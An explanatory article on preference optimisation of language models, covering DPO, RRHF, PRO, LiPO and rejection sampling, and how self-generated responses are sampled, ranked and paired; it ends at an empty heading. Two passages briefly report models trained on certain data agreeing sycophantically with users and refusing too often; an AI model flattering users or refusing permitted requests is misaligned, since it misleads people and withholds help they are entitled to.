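# Training a language model on ranked responses that include its own

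## How preference optimisation works

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or a program ranks several responses to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model so that it gives more probability to the higher-ranked ones. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text and seen examples of good answers. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The ranked responses may come from people or other language models, but many methods take some or all of them from the model being trained.

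### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever tokens have come so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers, one per token. With x for the prompt and y for a response of T tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

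Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over all the responses it could give. Sampling means drawing from that distribution token by token, so the same prompt usually yields a different response each time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and these products are tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. The formulas therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

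Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change these probabilities. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make each response more probable, by minimising the loss −log π(y | x). Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the original training on raw text uses the same loss. Fine-tuning uses different data and leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Hired contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.

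Fine-tuning on demonstrations can only make a given text more likely. It doesn't show the model which of two plausible responses is better, or what to avoid. Good demonstrations are also expensive. The practical case for training on comparisons is that people often find it easier to judge two responses than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

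### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs some account of how a judgement comes about. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

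The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to another score for the same prompt.

The preference model allows for noisy judges, which is necessary because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But it gives each response a single score for everybody, so it can't represent groups of people who want different things. Methods that build on it have the same problem. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating preferences as uniform can skew a language model towards the majority's taste.

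Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which falls as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. OpenAI solved this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

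### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to adjust the policy until its responses score as high as possible. Taken literally this goes wrong, because the reward model is an estimate and is reliable only on responses similar to those it learned from. The usual goal therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

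Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated here by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all responses. The number β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

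The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If the reference model makes two responses equally likely and one scores a point higher, the best policy makes that one 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

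No computer can calculate Z(x), the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, because it is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning avoids calculating it by repeatedly sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy a little. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization).

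### The DPO loss

DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues found. If the best policy follows from the reward, one can also turn the formula round and read the reward off the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response:

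$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. As before, β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. The outer −log σ is the earlier reward-model loss, with the policy in place of the reward model.

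At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the chosen response a 50% chance of winning. Reaching 90% with β = 0.1 requires the chosen response's probability to grow by a factor of about three and a half billion relative to the rejected one's. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a relative gain of about 12% per token is enough in a response of 200 tokens.

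Each training step pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Both pushes are strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order, and weak for pairs it already separates well. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, training does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable. Lambert notes that both responses often become less probable, the rejected one more so.

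DPO works on pairs. Other ranking losses, such as RRHF and PRO, both from 2023, take a longer ranked list at once.

The earlier goal, maximising reward minus a penalty, averages over responses that the policy itself writes. The DPO loss instead averages over the response pairs in the dataset, and the formula does not require the policy to have written either response in a pair.

### Writing, ranking and learning

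Preference optimisation can be split into three jobs: writing candidate responses, ranking them, and learning from the ranking. For example, the prompt "What can I use instead of an egg in pancakes?" might have three candidate responses. Response A suggests a quarter of a cup of mashed banana, or a spoonful of ground flaxseed in water. Response B says that there are many substitutes and the choice depends on the user's needs. Response C says that pancakes can't be made without eggs. A sensible ranking is A, then B, then C.

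The three ranked responses to a prompt could all come from people, from three other language models (one each), or from the policy itself. Sampling the policy three times on the same prompt gives three different answers, some better than others. Mixtures are also common, such as one human answer and two from the policy.

A person can rank the three responses, a reward model can score them, or a large language model can act as judge and pick the best. The policy can also be prompted to grade its own answers.

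The learning step is less flexible because it must change the policy. People cannot do this step, though another model may help. In the InstructGPT recipe, a separate reward model first learned from the human rankings, and the policy then learned from the reward model's scores. With DPO, the policy learns directly from the ranking.

These choices are largely independent. InstructGPT used responses written mostly by the fine-tuned model and rankings made by people. Later DPO runs typically used responses from a pool of other models and rankings from a strong judge model. When two methods give different results, it helps to check which of the three jobs was done by a different person or model.

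### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, data that the learner produced itself is called on-policy. Strictly, the term covers only data from the policy exactly as it stands at the moment of the update, and all other data is off-policy. People who work on preference data use the term more loosely. Lambert describes the common usage as covering responses from that version of the model, such as the checkpoint just before preference training starts, or even from a closely related model.

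The looser usage is reasonable because responses can be more or less on-policy. The most on-policy responses come from the current policy and are used for a single update. Next are responses used for several updates, during which the policy changes, then responses from the last round's policy, then those from a sibling model, and finally those written by an unrelated model or a person. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods along these lines. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, makes one update per sampled response. PPO may make several, with a safeguard that filters out responses on which the policy has changed too much. Standard DPO samples nothing during training, so its stored responses become more off-policy as training goes on.

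In principle, DPO starts out fairly close to on-policy. The recipe in the original paper begins by sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model and having people compare them. But sampling and labelling cost money, and Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would prefer to reuse public datasets. For cases where the model that generated a dataset's responses was unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

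Reusing existing responses became the norm. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods consist of responses from various models, with labels from a frontier model showing which response is better. UltraFeedback was the first such dataset. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains only on responses the policy has just generated. Comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning therefore often differ in both the algorithm and the source of the responses.

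There is some theoretical reason to think that the second of these matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the policy which minimises the DPO loss is the reference model reweighted by how much more often each response appears as chosen than as rejected. They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if that response could never appear in the data. The theorem is idealised, because training a real network on one response shifts the probabilities of many others. Still, it suggests both a benefit and a drawback to using other models' responses. They may include good answers that the policy would almost never write, but they may also add comparisons between texts that the policy was never going to produce, which would leave what it does write unchanged.

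### How the experiments measure success

Most experiments use one of a few measures. One is the reward-model score, which is the average score a reward model gives the policy's responses to prompts kept out of training. It takes little compute, but it provides little information if the same reward model also ranked the training data.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers the policy's response to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic benchmark that measures win rate on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge.

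The length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2 estimates what the win rate would be if both sides wrote equally long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* because the judge favours long answers. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the difference in length to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's plain win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to be detailed, while the corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

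## How the list of responses is generated and ranked

To build a ranked list, developers choose prompts and writers, sample candidate responses, score them, discard the unusable ones, and turn the scores into training pairs or a graded list. Each step limits what the policy can learn. If every candidate makes the same mistake, ranking them will not correct it, and the policy learns almost nothing from a pair ordered at random.

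### Prompts and writers

Many recipes take their prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open language model, describes a preference dataset whose prompts all come from there. A conversation with five assistant messages yields five prompts, each containing the conversation up to the message to be rewritten. If a reward model will score the responses, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, advise using prompts like those in its training data, because its scores are most reliable there.

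If the policy is to write some or all of the candidates, the developer must also decide how to sample from it.

### Sampling from the policy

The main setting is the temperature T, which changes the probability p(i) of each possible next token i:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 69%, 26% and 5%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even, which produces more varied text with more mistakes.

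Two further settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few tokens when one continuation dominates and many when several are plausible. Khaki and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1, with k = 50 and p = 0.98.

Beam search is deterministic. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished responses, say four, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the four most probable results. The four finished responses often share a long opening and differ by a few words. Diverse beam search divides the unfinished responses into groups and penalises each group for choosing tokens that earlier groups chose at the same position. The RRHF paper compared several of these methods in 2023.

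Even random samples from one policy resemble each other. Fine-tuning concentrates probability on a narrow range of styles, and an early word such as "Yes" constrains the rest of the response. The samples also draw on the same knowledge. If a policy gets a fact wrong 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight samples will be wrong (0.95⁸), and ranking them then rewards only differences in wording. With 64 samples, that chance falls to 4%.

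### What more samples bring

Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. How much this gains depends on how the scores are distributed. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, approximate the scores for a single prompt with a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, the best of n samples lies on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

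$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of samples that score below z.

| Samples per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the best | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.75 |

Going from 1 sample to 4 raises the ranker's score for the best response by about one standard deviation on average. Going from 4 to 16 adds only 0.74 and takes four times as many samples. Quality increases less than the score does. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average only 0.88 standard deviations better in quality than a single sample.

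In an early experiment, sampling more than eight responses per prompt brought almost no benefit. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to summarise forum posts by ranking its own summaries. According to the ranker, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 86.2% of the time with 8 samples per post and 86.4% with 64. Increasing the trained model's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised the figure to 96.1%.

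### Scoring similar responses

A reward model scores each response separately, so eight candidates need eight calls. A pairwise ranker takes two responses at once and outputs which is better. Comparing every pair among eight candidates needs 28 calls, while a knockout tournament needs seven. Zhao and colleagues trained both kinds of ranker on the same human judgements of summaries. On held-out comparisons, the pairwise ranker matched human judgements 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%. The researchers suggest that the pairwise ranker does better because people also judged the summaries in pairs.

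Developers still measure automatic rankers against human raters, but human raters are slow and expensive. Having them rank a whole list saves some time because they read the prompt only once. Using large models as judges is cheaper, and Khaki and colleagues put GPT-4's agreement with human preferences on one benchmark at over 80%. However, these models may favour text from related models, and some favour whichever response comes first, so developers shuffle the order.

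All these agreement rates average over easy and hard pairs. Responses from the same policy form many hard pairs, mostly in the middle of the list. Among eight normally distributed scores, the best and worst are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart, but the fourth and fifth are only 0.3 apart. If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, a judge would order the best and worst correctly about 95% of the time, and the middle two 58% of the time. The full order of a list is therefore quite noisy, even if the ranker is accurate about the extremes.

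When a prompt has a checkable answer, responses can be sorted by correctness instead of by a ranker. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that compares screenshots from before and after an action in a graphical interface and gives a verdict. The developers sampled five responses per input at temperature 0.8 and sorted them by whether the verdict was correct. They discarded truncated, badly formatted and duplicate responses, and kept only inputs that still had at least one correct and one incorrect response. The 880 inputs produced 559 pairs, so more than a third of the inputs yielded no pair. Sorting by verdict also doesn't detect responses that reach a correct verdict through a wrong explanation.

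### Choosing the pairs

Once the candidates have scores, the developer must decide which pairs to train on. Using all 28 pairs from eight responses wastes little data but includes pairs with nearly equal scores. The most common rule for self-generated responses takes the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Another pairs the best with a random other candidate. Khaki and colleagues tested both rules on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using prompts from two datasets. They also tested their own rule, which applies the σ function to the difference between two scores and keeps every pair for which the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points.

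On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 5.12. Best against worst raised this to 5.34 with one dataset and 5.24 with the other, while best against random lowered it to 5.07 and 5.04. On an early version of AlpacaEval, which measured the win rate over an older OpenAI model on 300 questions, the starting model scored 60.2%. The two rules were almost equal there, at 72.5% and 70.0% with the first dataset and 69.2% and 69.9% with the second, with standard errors of about 2.6 points. The gap rule, with the 0.85 threshold and the stronger of two reward models, gave 74.2% and 74.9%.

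Pan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the rejected response matters little. The AlpacaEval results fit that reading. The MT-Bench results don't, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to settle such small differences. Khaki and colleagues attribute the lower MT-Bench scores to the random choice, which sometimes marks a good response as rejected.

Using the worst response as the rejected one causes problems when there are many samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral, then trained each model with DPO on its best and worst responses. Results did not improve steadily with more samples, and they got clearly worse for the Llama model that had already been tuned to follow instructions.

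To find out why, they selected seven responses for each prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These give 21 pairs, so they trained 84 policies, one for each pair on each of four models. In most cases the best pair had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this pair gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. With the same chosen response but a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

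A moderate gap here means a large one that avoids the extremes. Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss of the pairings whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. One plausible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is often broken text, which is easy to tell from a good answer and hardly ever written by the policy.

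The practical rule is to take the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. The worst of five stands in for the response two standard deviations below the mean, although under a normal distribution it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below on average. Results with this rule generally improved up to 200 samples per prompt, but the gain was modest for the extra sampling. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, while an earlier DPO run by other researchers had reached 48.2% with five.

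Pan and colleagues found a much smaller effect of the gap. When they widened it by changing only the rejected responses, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen responses at a similar gap raised it by 7 to 9 points. Part of the disagreement may come from the source of the responses, since Pan and colleagues used a mixture of models and Xiao and colleagues used the policy itself. Pan and colleagues' theory predicts a weak signal when chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution, as they do when a single policy generates both and only selection by score separates them.

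*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that small-gap pairs still help if the training method treats them differently. Its method gave a Qwen 2.5 model a length-controlled win rate of 3.45%, against 2.38% for standard DPO, but both rates are so low that the comparison is weak evidence.

### Whole lists with graded labels

Reducing a list to pairs loses information, and so does keeping only the order. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists of three responses, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A method that uses only the order, such as PRO with its longer lists, treats them identically, although the second is nearly a three-way tie.

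They sampled eight responses per prompt and had a pairwise ranker compare all of them. A response's label was its average probability of winning against the responses in the list. Their loss, LiPO-λ, is the DPO loss summed over all pairs, with a weight for each pair:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is the label, and τ is the response's place when the list is sorted by how much the policy has raised each response's probability relative to the reference model. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality, and is about 50 times as large for labels of 0.99 and 0.01 as for 0.51 and 0.49. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the policy's current order.

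Liu, Qin and colleagues trained small models on summaries of forum posts and on dialogue, and had a larger Google model compare their outputs with reference texts. On dialogue, LiPO-λ won 47.9% of comparisons, DPO on all pairs won 44.8%, and a loss that uses only the order of the list won 43.3%. On summaries, the three methods scored within about a point of each other, but human raters picked LiPO-λ's summary as the best 40% of the time, compared with 19% and 16% for the other two. LiPO-λ was the only method that improved steadily as lists grew longer.

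The labels matter less when people supply only an order. For a dataset with three human-ranked responses per prompt, the researchers derived labels from the ranks alone. LiPO-λ again came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 155 test prompts.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, also train on graded lists. They optimise a measure from search engines that gives most credit for putting the best items first. Sorting normally swaps items abruptly, which gradient-based training can't handle, so they replace each swap with a smooth approximation.

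### SLiC-HF and statistical rejection sampling

Two Google projects from 2023 tested whether ranking a model's own samples works better than reusing stored comparisons. In SLiC-HF, the fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries of each post at temperature 0.7. A pairwise ranker then compared the summaries in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches gave one training pair. Because all the samples came from the same frozen model, Zhao and colleagues could generate and rank them in parallel before training began.

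Zhao and colleagues also trained the same model directly on 64,000 stored human comparisons between other models' summaries. This version beat human-written summaries 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the version trained on its own samples. When a reward model ranked the samples instead, the rate was 82.4%, so the advantage depended on the better ranker. That ranker also judged this test, which favours the model trained on its rankings. The researchers ran tests with human raters too, but left out the model trained on stored comparisons. The difference in stability was clearer. On stored data, the summaries kept getting longer as training went on, and the researchers had to pick a checkpoint from before they grew too long, whereas training on the model's own samples stabilised by itself.

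Statistical rejection sampling, or RSO, starts from a theoretical objection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best data for estimating the optimal policy would be pairs written by that policy. Nobody has that policy yet, but it equals the reference model reweighted by reward, so one can sample from the reference model and discard responses in such a way that the survivors look as if the optimal policy had written them. The rule accepts each response with probability

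$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. As in DPO, Z(x) drops out. With β = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the top response is always accepted, one that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance, and one that scores a full point lower has a 14% chance. As β approaches zero, the rule keeps only the highest-scoring responses, as in best-of-n. If β is very large, it accepts everything. The value of β thus expresses how far the developer trusts the reward model.

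Liu, Zhao and colleagues drew 64 samples per prompt, kept eight by this rule, paired them up, and used the ranker to pick the better response in each pair. They compared RSO with training on stored pairs and with training on eight unfiltered samples. The table shows the results with the DPO loss and a policy of 770 million parameters. The first two columns give win rates over reference texts, as judged by a large model, and the last two show how often human raters picked each version as the best of the three.

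| Training pairs | Summaries, AI judge | Dialogue, AI judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, from other models | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| Own samples, unfiltered | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| Own samples, filtered by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

RSO scored highest in every column. The evidence for training on unfiltered samples is weaker, because human raters liked the resulting summaries less than those of the model trained on stored pairs. The stored pairs also had human labels and different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. Much of RSO's benefit may come from selecting good responses out of a larger pool, since a full tournament among all 64 samples scored 71.1% on summaries, close to RSO's 71.9%. The filter can only choose among those 64 samples, so it can imitate the optimal policy only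 with responses the reference model already writes fairly often.

### Recent open recipes

In reports on open models from 2025 and 2026, the share of the data that the policy writes varies widely. EngGPT2 wrote none of its candidate responses. Two Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, wrote them, as they did for SmolLM 3. The same two models wrote part of Olmo 3's preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks that data down into 125,000 pairs from the Qwen models, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs, so neither response came from Olmo in at least 48% of the pairs. Training on the Qwen pairs alone made the model agree with users sycophantically more often than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

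The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a failed attempt to improve the GPT-judged part. They replaced the models that wrote the responses with stronger ones, but the trained model got no better. They attribute this to all the candidates being so good that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. When they rebuilt the pairs to have more contrast, the new data clearly outperformed the older set. Before filtering, the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs.

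Other recipes add the policy's responses to a pool. *Thomson* (2026) describes a dataset in which several open models, none from the judge's family, answer each prompt and the judge compares the answers in pairs. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the policy's answer if it ranked third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up, so the policy's answers are mostly used as rejected responses. For *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a family of Hebrew models, GPT-4o compared the policy's response with the chosen response from an existing dataset, and either could win. The developers also sampled responses with an added instruction to answer in Hebrew or English, then deleted the instruction from the training pair.

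The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for using self-generated responses, at least for refusals. The developers considered using human-written refusals to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, but the fine-tuned model gave these texts very low probability. Training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training towards its own refusals had neither effect.

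## What a ranking loss does with a response the model wrote itself

A ranking loss raises the probability of some responses in a list and lowers that of others. The weight it gives each response depends on the response's rank and, for some losses, on how probable the response already is. Self-generated responses are usually the most probable in a mixed list, because sampling favours probable text. RRHF and PRO compare raw probabilities, so they treat a self-generated response differently from another model's response at the same rank. DPO compares each probability with its value before training, so the weight it gives responses at the first step doesn't depend on who wrote them.

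### The RRHF and PRO losses

Both losses score a response y by its average log-probability per token:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Averaging the log-probability over tokens makes long and short responses comparable. A 200-token response that averages −0.8 per token has a total log-probability of −160, while a 100-token response that averages −1.4 has a total of −140. Ranking by total would put the shorter response first, even though the policy gives its tokens lower probabilities on average.

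Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, sum a hinge over all pairs in the list, with r for the ranker's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; s(y_i) - s(y_j)\big) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{top}} \mid x)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response already has the higher average. Otherwise it adds the difference between the two averages. For every pair in the wrong order, the gradient raises the better response's average and lowers the worse one's, each with weight 1 regardless of the size of the difference. The last term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the top response. In preliminary experiments, Yuan and colleagues multiplied the ranking part by 10 and by 100, and both did worse.

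In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues compare RRHF with SLiC-HF, whose hinge loss includes a margin, so it penalizes the model until the better response scores higher than the worse one by a fixed amount. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out of RRHF because results were good without it and tuning it takes time.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, treat a ranking as a chain of choices. The best response should win against all the others, then the next best against everything below it, and so on down to the last two. In its plain form, the PRO loss for responses y₁ to yₙ, in order from best to worst, is

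$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(y_k)\big)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp\big(s(y_i)\big)}$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives the DPO loss as the two-response case of Plackett–Luce, using each response's log-ratio to the reference model as its score.

The full PRO loss makes two additions. It adds the supervised loss on the top response, with a weight of 0.05(n − 1)², which is 0.05 for two responses and 0.2 for three. It also divides every score by a temperature that depends on the reward model. In the choice that response k should win, each lower response i has the temperature

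$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i}$$

and response k takes the smallest of these. Dividing by the temperature means multiplying by the reward gap, so the push against a response that scored almost as well as the winner is small.

### The DPO gradient

The DPO gradient is a difference between two pushes, multiplied by a weight that changes during training:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

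In DPO, every pair starts training with a gradient weight of β/2, because the implicit reward r̂ is zero for both responses. DPO uses total log-probabilities, so the full weight applies to each token, whereas RRHF and PRO divide the ranking gradient by the response's length.

The description in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) of a large β as making the policy move aggressively is true of the first training step, but not of where training ends. Reaching 90% confidence in the chosen response takes a ninefold relative gain at β = 1 and a gain of billions of times at β = 0.1.

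### A worked example

Suppose the policy gives the chosen response to a prompt an average log-probability of −1.6 per token and the rejected one −1.4, so it has them in the wrong order. It then writes a third response, which averages −0.8. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 20%, 25% and 45%. The table shows the PRO loss, without temperature or the supervised term, for each place the ranker could give the new response. A push is positive if training raises a response's average and negative if training lowers it.

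| Place of the self-generated response | PRO loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Push on self-generated | RRHF's push on self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the list | 0.80 | +0.55 | −0.55 | – | – |
| Top | 1.49 | +0.32 | −0.82 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.93 | +0.78 | −0.63 | −0.15 | −1 |
| Last | 2.53 | +0.78 | +0.37 | −1.15 | −2 |

In the middle row, exponentiating the three averages gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, so the self-generated response has half of the total. The loss first favors the chosen response over the other two, which pushes the self-generated response down by 0.50. It then favors the self-generated response over the rejected one. The self-generated response already has 65% of their combined total, so the loss pushes it up by only 0.35. The net push is −0.15.

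PRO therefore raises an already probable response only a little when it ranks well, but lowers it a lot when it ranks badly. If another model had written the third response, with an average of −2.4, PRO would raise it from the same middle rank with weight 0.56. As a side effect, ranking the self-generated response last makes PRO raise the rejected response, which now ranks above it.

RRHF treats the model's own responses less evenly. If the ranker puts a self-generated response first, that response already has the highest average log-probability, so the hinge term doesn't raise its probability and only the supervised term makes the policy more likely to write it. If the ranker puts the response lower, the hinge term lowers its probability at full strength.

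PRO's temperature can reverse the result in the middle row. With reward-model scores of 1.0 for the chosen response, 0.8 for the self-generated one and −1.0 for the rejected one, PRO raises the self-generated response with weight 0.28. This happens because the self-generated response scores close to the chosen one, which weakens the downward push, and far above the rejected one, which strengthens the upward push.

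Song and colleagues added self-generated responses to their lists but did not let those responses rank first, because the policy otherwise overfitted to the reward model. Under that rule, neither the push toward the top-ranked response nor the supervised term can reinforce a self-generated response, so the policy learns from its own text mainly what to write less often.

With DPO, a high starting probability doesn't create this handicap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a version of DPO for whole lists in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. At its first step all three responses have equal shares, so the pushes, in multiples of β, are +0.67 for the top response, +0.17 for the middle one and −0.83 for the last.

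### What happens without the supervised term

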